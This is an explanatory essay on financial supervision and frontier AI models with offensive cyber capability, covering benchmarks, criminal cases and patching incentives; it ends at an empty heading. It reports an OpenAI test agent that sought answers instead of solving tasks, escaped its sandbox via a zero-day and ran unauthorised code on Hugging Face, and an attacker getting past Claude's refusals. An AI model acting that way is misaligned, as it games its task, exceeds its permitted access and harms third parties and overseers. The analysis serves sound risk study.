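# How financial supervisors should respond to frontier AI models with offensive cyber capability

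## Financial supervisors, shared infrastructure and software flaws

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers, securities markets and payment systems. In the United States, the main bank supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees nationally chartered banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Bank of England supervises British banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority. For most of their history, these authorities worried mainly about bad loans and cash shortages. They now also worry about software, because a bank cannot make payments when its computers fail. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier AI model (one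 of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that could find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. Supervisors had authority over the banks that run this software, but not over Anthropic.

### What supervisors do

Regulation means writing the rules for banks, while supervision, as the Federal Reserve explains in *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities*, means monitoring and examining banks to see that they obey the rules and run themselves soundly. Both can serve a microprudential aim, which is to keep each institution sound, or a macroprudential aim, which is to keep the financial system as a whole working. These aims can conflict. A bank that sells assets in a falling market protects itself, but if every bank does so, prices fall further and all of them lose. Supervisors traditionally concentrated on individual institutions,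 and they learned from the crisis of 2007–09 that this was too narrow. Cyber risk raises both kinds of concern, as Brando, Kotidis and colleagues (2022) observed in *Implications of Cyber Risk for Financial Stability*. A theft from one bank harms that bank, but a flaw in a program that hundreds of banks run can harm them all at once.

Rules are a supervisor's most general tool, but they are slow to make. An agency publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text before issuing it. The OCC and FDIC proposed a rule about their own enforcement powers in October 2025 and finalized it in August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November, just over a year after the proposal, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Guidance, which sets out what the supervisor regards as good practice, is quicker to issue but lacks the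 binding force of a rule.

Supervisors learn much of what they know from examinations. Federal law requires an on-site examination at least once a year for the state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, or every 18 months for small, healthy ones. Full-time teams of examiners monitor the largest institutions. Banks also file regular financial reports, and examiners can request more information, such as details of a bank's suppliers. An examiner who finds a weakness may make an informal observation, which leaves the bank to decide what to do, or issue a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to act. Supervisors can back these up with orders to stop a practice, fines and, in extreme cases, the end of a bank's deposit insurance. They can also try persuasion, through a speech, a telephone call or an invitation to a meeting. A bank does not have to go along, but its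 chief executive will normally take a call from the authority that examines it.

American agencies base their sanctions on harm to the individual bank. Under the OCC and FDIC's August rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies may treat a practice as unsafe only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or to cost the deposit insurance fund money. They can issue a matter requiring attention at a lower probability of harm, or for a breach of banking law. Poor cyber defences can qualify, and the agencies named unsupported operating systems and weak patch management as faults that other controls may not make up for.

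One commenter on the draft objected that a large bank could cause or spread a problem without suffering much financially. The agencies replied that systemic risk is a separate concept, outside the scope of the rule. The objection is strong in the case of shared software. If five hundred banks run the same flawed program and each faces a small chance of a moderate loss, an examiner may find that no bank exceeds the threshold, no matter how bad the result would be if all five hundred failed together.

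The Federal Reserve did not join that rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as the law firm Crowell noted in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In an April memo to Federal Reserve staff, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), Guynn and Williams also told the teams responsible for the largest banks to stop "horizontal reviews", in which examiners look at the same subject across many banks, unless a senior official decides that the benefits to those banks or to US financial stability outweigh the costs. A horizontal review is the ordinary examination best suited to finding weaknesses that banks share, so finding them will depend heavily on how readily that official grants exceptions.

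### One payment and its shared parts

Suppose a customer taps a card to buy $40 of groceries. The terminal sends a message to the shop's bank, or to a processing company working for it. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard passes the message to the bank that issued the card. A program there checks that the card is valid, the account can cover the purchase and nothing suggests fraud, then returns an approval within a second or two. No money has yet moved between the banks. Afterwards the network adds up what each bank owes across all its customers' purchases, and the banks settle the totals, commonly through a large-value payment system run by a central bank.

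Much of this happens on the shared infrastructure of finance, meaning systems that the bank did not build and that other banks also use. The software that keeps its account balances may come from a vendor that serves hundreds of other banks, and may run in the data centre of a cloud company that also hosts the bank's competitors. The vendor's program relies on an operating system, a database and encryption code. Some of that code is open source, so anyone can read and reuse it, and it may have only a few volunteers maintaining it. A direct transfer between banks skips the card network but still needs ledger software, a host and a settlement system.

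The financial system is most concentrated at its financial market infrastructures, the systems that move, clear or settle payments, securities or derivatives for many institutions. At the end of 2015 the Federal Reserve oversaw 4,922 bank holding companies and eight designated infrastructures. It notes that the same large banks take part in all the major clearing houses, which often rely on similar sets of banks for payment services and emergency cash. Trouble at one clearing house can therefore spread to another even if the two have no direct technical or contractual link.

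Supervisors see some of these dependencies better than others. *How to Focus Cybersecurity Efforts on Financial Stability* (2017), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, listed outside vendors and cross-border service providers among the likely blind spots, because each regulator tends to see only what falls within its legal authority. The European Union has since required many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. However, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, warned in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the registers may miss dependencies further down the chain, including open source components. For example, a bank has a contract with its cloud provider but usually has none with the people who wrote the encryption code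 it uses, and it may not know that it uses that code.

### From discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Such flaws often sit in a program for years before anyone notices them. A criminal or an intelligence agency that finds one first may keep it secret, and finders can also sell flaws on a black market. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, and no patch (a software update that removes a vulnerability) exists for it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal market as well, in which companies pay researchers "bug bounties" to find flaws and report them.

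By convention, though no law requires it, a researcher who reports a flaw privately keeps quiet while the software's maker prepares a patch. This period often runs to 90 days for severe flaws, according to the ESRB. The maker then releases the patch, and the flaw appears in a public catalogue with an identifying number and a severity score of up to ten, where nine or more is critical. Until then, most banks can't start finding which of their systems contain the flawed code, judging the urgency, testing the patch and installing it.

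Publishing a patch also informs attackers. Anyone who has both the old and new versions of a program can compare them, and the changed lines show where the flaw was. If the new version rejects an overlong account number that the old one accepted, an attacker knows what to send to a machine still running the old one. The attacker must then write an exploit, the working code or procedure that uses the flaw to do harm. This used to take skilled people long enough to give defenders some weeks to respond. The ESRB reported that current AI models have cut those weeks to hours. For some critical systems, a bank may now need longer to test a patch than an attacker needs to derive an exploit from it.

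Updates need testing because a payment system exchanges data with dozens of others, and a change that is harmless in one may stop another or, worse, make it record the wrong amounts. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Estimates put the cost to Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. The episode is good evidence of the damage a bad update can do when it reaches everybody at once, but it is poor evidence of how carefully banks test, because CrowdStrike had sent the update to its customers' machines automatically.

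Other delays are harder to justify. Old systems may be difficult to repair, and a bank that rents its software has to wait for the vendor to fix it. The ESRB adds that financial rules require structured testing, validation and risk assessment before a bank changes a system, which keeps the system stable but slows the defence. The authorities could shorten that last delay, though they would have to accept more outages.

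The number of flaws makes all of this harder. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that the count also reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws. Banks rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and probable damage, and repair the worst first. But each ranking requires a separate assessment of the systems concerned, so a surge of critical reports can overwhelm the people who do it. An attacker can also combine several minor flaws, which a bank has reasonably left for later, into one serious attack.

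### How a cyber incident becomes a financial one

Most cyber incidents cost one firm money and don't affect others. The Office of Financial Research's *Cybersecurity and Financial Stability* (2017) lists three ways an incident could threaten the whole financial system: the loss of a service that has no substitute, the loss of confidence, and damage to data.

The clearest case of a lost service is an accidental software failure in 1985 at the Bank of New York, which stood between buyers and sellers of securities. The failure left the bank unable to pass on securities it had already received, so it had to pay the sellers but could not collect from the buyers. The Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion, its largest such loan at the time, to keep the trouble from spreading to the market. A loan was a good remedy because the bank still had the securities and mainly needed time.

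Depositors can lose confidence in a bank even when its computers are working. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so none can repay everyone at once, and a rumour that accounts are unsafe can itself cause a run. In South Korea in 2014, after hackers stole card data and phone numbers from a credit rating firm, many customers called or visited their banks and cancelled their cards. No banking crisis followed, and the thieves had not touched account balances.

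Altered balances would be much worse. If a bank cannot tell what its customers own, it cannot safely pay them, and other banks cannot safely deal with it. Restoring the accounts quickly may also be unsafe, because the newest backup may contain the same corruption and there is no time to check it in a market that settles trades every day. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) describes how a belief that account balances were lost for good could freeze lending between banks and then lead to runs. A central bank can lend the affected bank cash, but this does not restore its records. American banks and brokers have prepared for this with Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which each member keeps a protected copy of its customers' accounts in a common format. By early 2017 its members held 60 to 70 percent of US retail bank and brokerage accounts.

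The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 came closest to combining these dangers. Hackers used stolen credentials to send payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, and their software suppressed the transaction logs that staff would have used to spot the fraud. They tried to take $1 billion of Bangladesh's $27 billion in reserves and got $81 million. The Office of Financial Research judged that losing the full billion could have shaken confidence in the country's finances.

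None of these episodes brought down a financial system. The ESRB found in slides from 2024 that no truly systemic cyber incident had yet occurred, even after ransomware attacks on ION Trading, whose software matches derivatives trades for many firms, and on the securities lending platform EquiLend. The case for worry therefore rests more on reasoning about mechanisms than on past disasters, but that reasoning is fairly strong. The ESRB argued in 2026 that stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and rarely overlapping, and on advanced attacks being expensive. Cheap, automated attacks on common software weaken each of those conditions. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks across borders, asked financial and technology firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or through technology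 they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). In November the Bank of England wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to stability, with common technologies and providers tying institutions more closely together.

### A product from outside the banking system

A bank supervisor can press a bank to install patches faster, keep better backups of its records or plan for the loss of a supplier. Its power to examine banks does not let it make a software company write a patch sooner, or decide when an AI company releases a model and who may use it first. Laws in some places extend supervisors' reach to critical third parties, which are suppliers such as cloud companies whose failure could disrupt many institutions. However, a company can build a dangerous model without supplying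 any banks.

The ESRB concluded that an effective defence would need AI providers, software makers, security firms and open source maintainers to act together with financial institutions and authorities. Bank supervisors can give orders to only some of these parties and must rely mostly on persuasion with the rest. Banks respond to persuasion partly because the official making the request also oversees their examinations, a reason that does not apply to AI companies.

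## What frontier AI models can do to financial systems

Two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best AI models could barely complete a beginner's hacking exercise, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Since 2023 the institute has tested models for offensive cyber capability, meaning the ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and carry out intrusions. By December 2026 two OpenAI models were breaking into a fairly well protected simulated company network in every attempt they completed. The institute simulates the networks of generic companies rather than banks, so its results apply only indirectly to payments and deposits.

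### Tests of single skills

The institute's simplest tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a planted weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute has about 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a general technical background, while the hardest normally require at least ten years' experience in security.

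No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, in the comparison that Aldasoro and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, succeeded 71.4 percent of the time. The institute's first report on Mythos Preview had put it at 73 percent, so a gap of a few points is a poor basis for ranking the two. More importantly, a second company reached the same level within weeks, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have kept the capability scarce for long.

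To measure the trend, the AI Security Institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it estimated in November 2025. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by almost three, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six. At the faster rate, 16 minutes would become about an hour and a half after a year.

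The estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could not tell how much further the model's ability extended. The trend itself looks more reliable. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is dropped from the calculation, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the trend predicted. The institute also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what an attacker with a bigger budget could do.

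### Simulated company networks

A real intrusion requires many such skills in sequence. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines on which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to full control. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

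By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on the first simulated network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on a power plant's controls, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had doubled the model's success rate on the first network without launching a new product, so supervisors who reassess the danger only when a company announces a model could miss such improvements.

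These first networks were easy targets. The institute planted weaknesses in them, let the model start from inside and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. No security staff were there to respond. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks are well defended, but some of the small software suppliers they depend on probably are not.

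The institute then spent five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder network, Zero Energy. The network followed many recommended defensive practices and had no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced in June, failed every time.

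*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models built or repaired their own tools during the runs, which the institute had not seen before on its networks. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

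Zero Energy shows that models can succeed without relying on holes that testers left for them. But the test still favored the attacker in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The test network's lack of a security team may matter most for banks, which pay people to watch their networks. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September) that the model succeeded on all its tests of network attack and of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. However, it failed to break into fully hardened targets, and it scored only 52 percent on tests of evading detection, compared with 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A network without defenders does not test a model's ability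 to evade detection. Even so, the NCSC treated the December results as a change for everyone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Exploits and what an attack costs

The ExploitGym benchmark, which has 898 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities, comes close to measuring the attackers' side of the race between exploit and patch. In each task, the model receives evidence that a flaw exists and has to produce a working exploit. *When machines attack*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120 (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, produced 15.

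Mythos Preview therefore failed on more than four tasks in five. That offers limited reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need an exploit for every flaw and can move on when one attempt fails. The figures also date from the spring. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a different test of the same skill. OpenAI was worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

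In July, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the computing cost of a complete attack. They assumed it would use about 100 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text. At the prices of the time, that came to $5,000–10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50–100 with the cheapest.

The AI Security Institute's own costs were lower. A run of the same length cost it about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and would have cost an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute and the BIS probably differ in how they price the text that a model rereads at each step. Cheap runs do not necessarily make successful attacks cheap, however. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a criminal could pay for a thousand runs without completing an attack. At six successes in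 ten, the BIS estimate for Mythos Preview implies a cost of roughly $8,000–17,000 per completed attack. On either set of figures, computing costs would not deter a gang hoping to repeat the $81 million theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

### The case against alarm

Some security experts thought the reaction to Mythos Preview was overdone. In American Banker's April article *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, Alex Stamos of the AI safety startup Corridor called Anthropic's presentation a "marketing schtick", and the technology investor Ramez Naam saw a fairly normal release that continued the existing trend. Anthropic does gain when customers and governments believe its product is uniquely powerful. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, compared with 30 for OpenAI.

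The security firm Aisle took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave them to small, cheap models that anyone can download. These models "recovered much of the same analysis". Stanislav Fort, Aisle's chief scientist, concluded that a defender's advantage comes more from the system of tools and checks around a model than from the model itself.

Aisle's test is informative, but it started from flaws that Anthropic had already found. Recognising a flaw in a suspect piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, and explaining a flaw is easier than exploiting it. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced ten times as many working exploits as its predecessor. The AI Security Institute doesn't sell models, so the charge of marketing carries less weight against it. The sceptics were right that Mythos Preview was not unique, as soon became clear with GPT-5.5, but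 a capability is harder to contain when several companies can supply it.

Crisanto and colleagues' other good argument is that weak authentication, such as poor passwords, and known but unpatched flaws are still the leading causes of breaches. They cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers first got in through a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches and through misused credentials in 13 percent. Organisations had fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws identified by the US government's cybersecurity agency in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

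A bank could therefore use ordinary measures, which it should have taken anyway, to close many of the routes open to an AI model. But judging by the same figures, many organisations probably won't do so in time. Organisations that patch slowly can no longer count on exploits taking weeks to write. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told AFP that the faster pace also gave defenders a chance to fix many of the internet's hidden bugs.

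### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI in use at every stage of an attack. It classed 33 percent of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of that period and 56 percent in the second. The rise may partly reflect changes in whom Anthropic caught.

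The best-documented criminal case is a series of intrusions into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. One person, working mainly with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. That is more than the population of Mexico, so the total probably includes duplicate or outdated records. Gambit Security estimated that Claude Code, for which an entry-level subscription costs about $20 a month, carried out 75 percent of the remote hacking activity.

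Crisanto and colleagues describe the campaign as a human-directed hybrid. The attacker broke into several agencies by hand, and Claude repeatedly refused requests or asked for proof of authorisation, though the attacker found ways around this. Standard measures such as patching could have removed many of the flaws involved. The AI mainly added speed and volume. It sorted through data from hundreds of servers, which would normally take a team of analysts, and adapted attacks to unfamiliar systems within hours. The campaign supports the sceptics' view of how attackers get in, but it undermines any assumption that a large campaign needs a large organisation.

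In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without any criminal directing it. OpenAI was running an internal test based on ExploitGym with the agent, a system in which a model plans and uses tools by itself. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It was told to solve the tasks but searched for the answers instead. It exploited a zero-day to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and ran unauthorised code on the company's live systems.

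Hugging Face reported that the intrusion gave limited access to internal data and credentials and changed nothing the public sees. Its own AI tools helped it detect the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power, so a member of the public could not easily have done the same. Still, the case is stronger evidence than any simulation that these abilities carry over to real systems. It also shows that an AI company's test could cause an intrusion at a bank or one of its suppliers before the model is on sale.

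There is less direct evidence from banks. In October, CrowdStrike said that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code in a hack on South Korean banks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Reuters). This attribution is tentative and comes from one company, which sells protection against such attacks. It does not establish how much of the work the AI did or whether any bank had to interrupt its services. Until investigators publish details, the case gives some reason to think that criminals are trying these tools on banks, but supports little beyond that.

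### Defenders in the short and long run

AI models can also help the people who repair software. A software maker can examine its code before release, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose through its Project Glasswing programme. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found around 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them serious. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the model's announcement, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

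If software makers keep fixing flaws at this rate, they may eliminate the old ones and catch most new ones before release. Attackers would then have less to find, however good their models were. That depends on new code, much of it now written with AI, adding flaws more slowly than makers remove them. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the number of fixes will stay high or fall.

The transition is more dangerous because finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In April, more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI saw a benefit, since Anthropic's partners could fix them before they became public. But that advantage lasts only until attackers have a similar model, and it doesn't help banks that wait for a vendor's patch.

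Defenders also have more to protect. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 systems and an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way into each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding a way into at least one system. If better tools raise the chance for each system to 0.3 percent, the chance of finding a way into at least one rises to 95 percent. To bring that back to 63 percent, the bank must remove two-thirds of the risk across all its systems, including the old ones that are hardest to repair. Getting into one system is only the start of a serious attack, so the bank can still limit the damage by detecting the intruder and keeping its systems separate.

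### Models that anyone can download

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Developers lose those controls once they publish the weights, and users can remove any remaining safeguards.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on single tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on simulated networks. The institute considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than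 single tasks. It also cautioned that both comparisons used models older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they do not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump those two made.

An article in Lawfare argued the same month that open models were already extremely useful for some attack tasks, and that nobody could now confine such abilities to well-meaning users. Tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer released the weights that summer, support this only in part. The institute and its American counterpart evaluated the model together in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that it scored 32 percent on exploit development, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting 41 harder tasks, which required running code of the attacker's choosing through flaws in Chrome's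 engine, but it succeeded on none of them, while the leading closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

The gap was narrower on some longer attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one demanding set of scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved some of them in early 2026. Kimi K3 did so by August, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, although closed models remained more reliable at completing an operation. A single figure for the lag therefore hides considerable variation between skills. If a lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, a comparable open model would appear between March and June 2027, and nobody could withdraw it after release.

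## Why each bank acting alone does too little

A bank that patches its systems protects itself first of all, so it has good commercial reasons to patch. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries through a flaw in Windows, but it spared firms that had installed the latest updates, as Kashyap and Wetherilt point out in *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk*. However, a bank pays the whole cost of its patching, while part of the benefit goes to other banks. This can create a collective action problem, in which each bank follows its own incentives and all of them end up worse off.

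Some of that outside benefit is easy to overlook. An attack on one bank can undermine confidence in banks that weren't attacked. The price of popular software doesn't reflect the added danger of all its users sharing the same weakness. Kashyap and Wetherilt also observe that banks' plans to call in outside specialists after an attack may fail if many banks need help at once. A bank that keeps attackers out leaves more specialists free for the others, but nobody pays it for doing so.

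### One patch, ten banks

Suppose ten banks share a software component with a newly published flaw. Patching it urgently costs each bank $3 million in staff time and interrupted services. Each bank that patches reduces its own expected losses by $2 million and every other bank's by $0.5 million.

However many other banks patch, a bank that patches spends $3 million to save itself $2 million, so it ends up $1 million worse off than if it had waited. No bank therefore patches. Yet each patch would save the ten banks a combined $6.5 million, more than twice its cost. If all ten patched, each would spend $3 million and save $6.5 million, a net gain of $3.5 million. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

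Now suppose the banks save nothing until all ten have patched, and each then saves the same $6.5 million. This could happen if a payment system had an old, insecure way of connecting, which its operator could not switch off until the last bank had stopped using it. A bank that expects the other nine to patch will patch too, because it spends $3 million to save $6.5 million. If it expects even one of them not to patch, it won't patch either, because it would spend $3 million and save nothing. "All patch" and "none patch" are both stable, meaning that no bank can gain by changing its choice alone.

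The table gives one bank's net gain, in millions of dollars, in the piecemeal version, where every patch helps, and in the all-or-nothing version.

| Other banks that patch | Piecemeal: patch | Piecemeal: wait | All-or-nothing: patch | All-or-nothing: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

In the all-or-nothing version, a meeting where the banks make credible promises to patch may be enough, because no bank wants to break its promise if it believes the rest will keep theirs. A bank will patch if it thinks the chance that all nine others will patch is above 46 percent, which is $3 million divided by $6.5 million. If it judges each of the others separately, it must be about 92 percent sure of every one, or more than 99 percent sure if there are a hundred banks. A supervisor can build that confidence by having each chief executive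 commit in front of the others, and by checking beforehand that each bank is able to deliver, since a bank still waiting for its vendor's patch can't make a credible promise.

A meeting alone would fail in the piecemeal version, because each bank would gain $1 million by breaking a promise to patch. A penalty of more than $1 million for not patching would outweigh that gain, but if examiners catch only half of the offenders, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. The banks could also split the cost of all their patches equally. Each would then pay only a tenth of the cost of its own patch, or $0.3 million, and would patch willingly. Someone would have to audit the bills, though, because each bank would be spending mostly other banks' money.

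A smaller group of banks could patch together, but the arrangement would be fragile. If four banks patched, each would gain $0.5 million, while each of the six banks outside the group would gain $2 million without patching. Every member would rather be outside the group, so the group would need a binding contract too.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes three kinds of security game by how the parties' efforts combine, and illustrates each with a city's walls. In a total effort game, safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as when a wall's strength reflects all the builders' work. In a weakest link game, it depends on whoever does least, as when attackers can cross a wall at its lowest point. In a best shot game, it depends on whoever does most, as when a city has several walls and only the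 highest matters.

In the model, party *i* chooses an effort *x<sub>i</sub>*, which costs *c<sub>i</sub>* per unit, and receives a value *v<sub>i</sub>* if the system keeps working. Its expected payoff is *P(F)v<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the sum of the efforts (total effort), the minimum (weakest link) or the maximum (best shot). Under total effort and best shot, the party with the most to gain per dollar makes all the effort and the rest free ride. That party still does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. Under weakest link, reliability depends on the party with the least to gain per dollar, since nobody benefits from exceeding its effort. Adding parties whose costs differ therefore tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

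The piecemeal version of the ten-bank example is close to total effort, and the all-or-nothing version is a weakest-link game. The difference affects whether a supervisor should ask one bank to go first. Varian found that in a weakest-link game, acting in turn leads to the best of the stable outcomes, because each party knows the next will match its effort if doing so is worthwhile. Under total effort, acting in turn can reduce reliability, because the first party may do nothing and leave the job to the next.

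Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, showed that the same firms can face either problem, depending on what protection costs. In their example, two airlines transfer bags to each other. An airline that doesn't screen its bags has a 10 percent chance of loading a bomb onto its own plane and a 20 percent chance of passing one to the other airline, and an explosion costs 1,000. Screening is worth 100 to an airline if the other one screens too, but only 80 if the other does not, because a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway.

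If screening costs less than 80, both airlines screen without being told to. Between 80 and 100, they may both screen or both not screen, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. Between 100 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if both did. A supervisor who makes patching cheaper, for instance by simplifying the tests that financial rules require, might therefore make it possible for banks to solve the problem by agreeing to patch, without being compelled.

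Computer networks are worse than airlines in this respect. A bomb destroys one plane, but an intruder who gets into one computer can often reach all the others. If nine of ten airlines don't screen, screening is worth about 82 to the remaining airline under Kunreuther and Heal's formula. If nine of ten computers on a network are unprotected, protecting the last one is worth only about 13. Separate banks probably fall in between, since each has barriers around its own network.

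Trouble at one bank can affect others. In November 2023 the ransomware group LockBit got into the Chinese bank ICBC through a flaw in Citrix, remote-access software that banks commonly use. The attack impaired systems for clearing trades in US Treasury securities, according to slides by Anand, Duley and Gai (2024).

Supervisors may not have to persuade every bank. In a sequel, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) described three airlines, one of which is especially likely to pass bombs to the others. Screening costs that airline 200 and the others 85 each. At first none screens, and the risky airline expects to lose 352 and the others 433 each. If a regulator compels only the risky airline to screen, screening becomes worthwhile for the other two, and they follow. All three end up better off, and the other two could even have paid the risky airline to start screening.

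On certain assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest in this way is also the easiest to persuade, and it consists of the firms whose failures would do the most harm to others. For a shared payment service, choosing firms by size might miss some of these, such as a mid-sized bank that clears trades for many others, or a software vendor. But tipping works only where one firm's effort makes another's more worthwhile, so it does nothing in the piecemeal version, where patching loses a bank $1 million regardless of what the others do.

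### Searching for flaws

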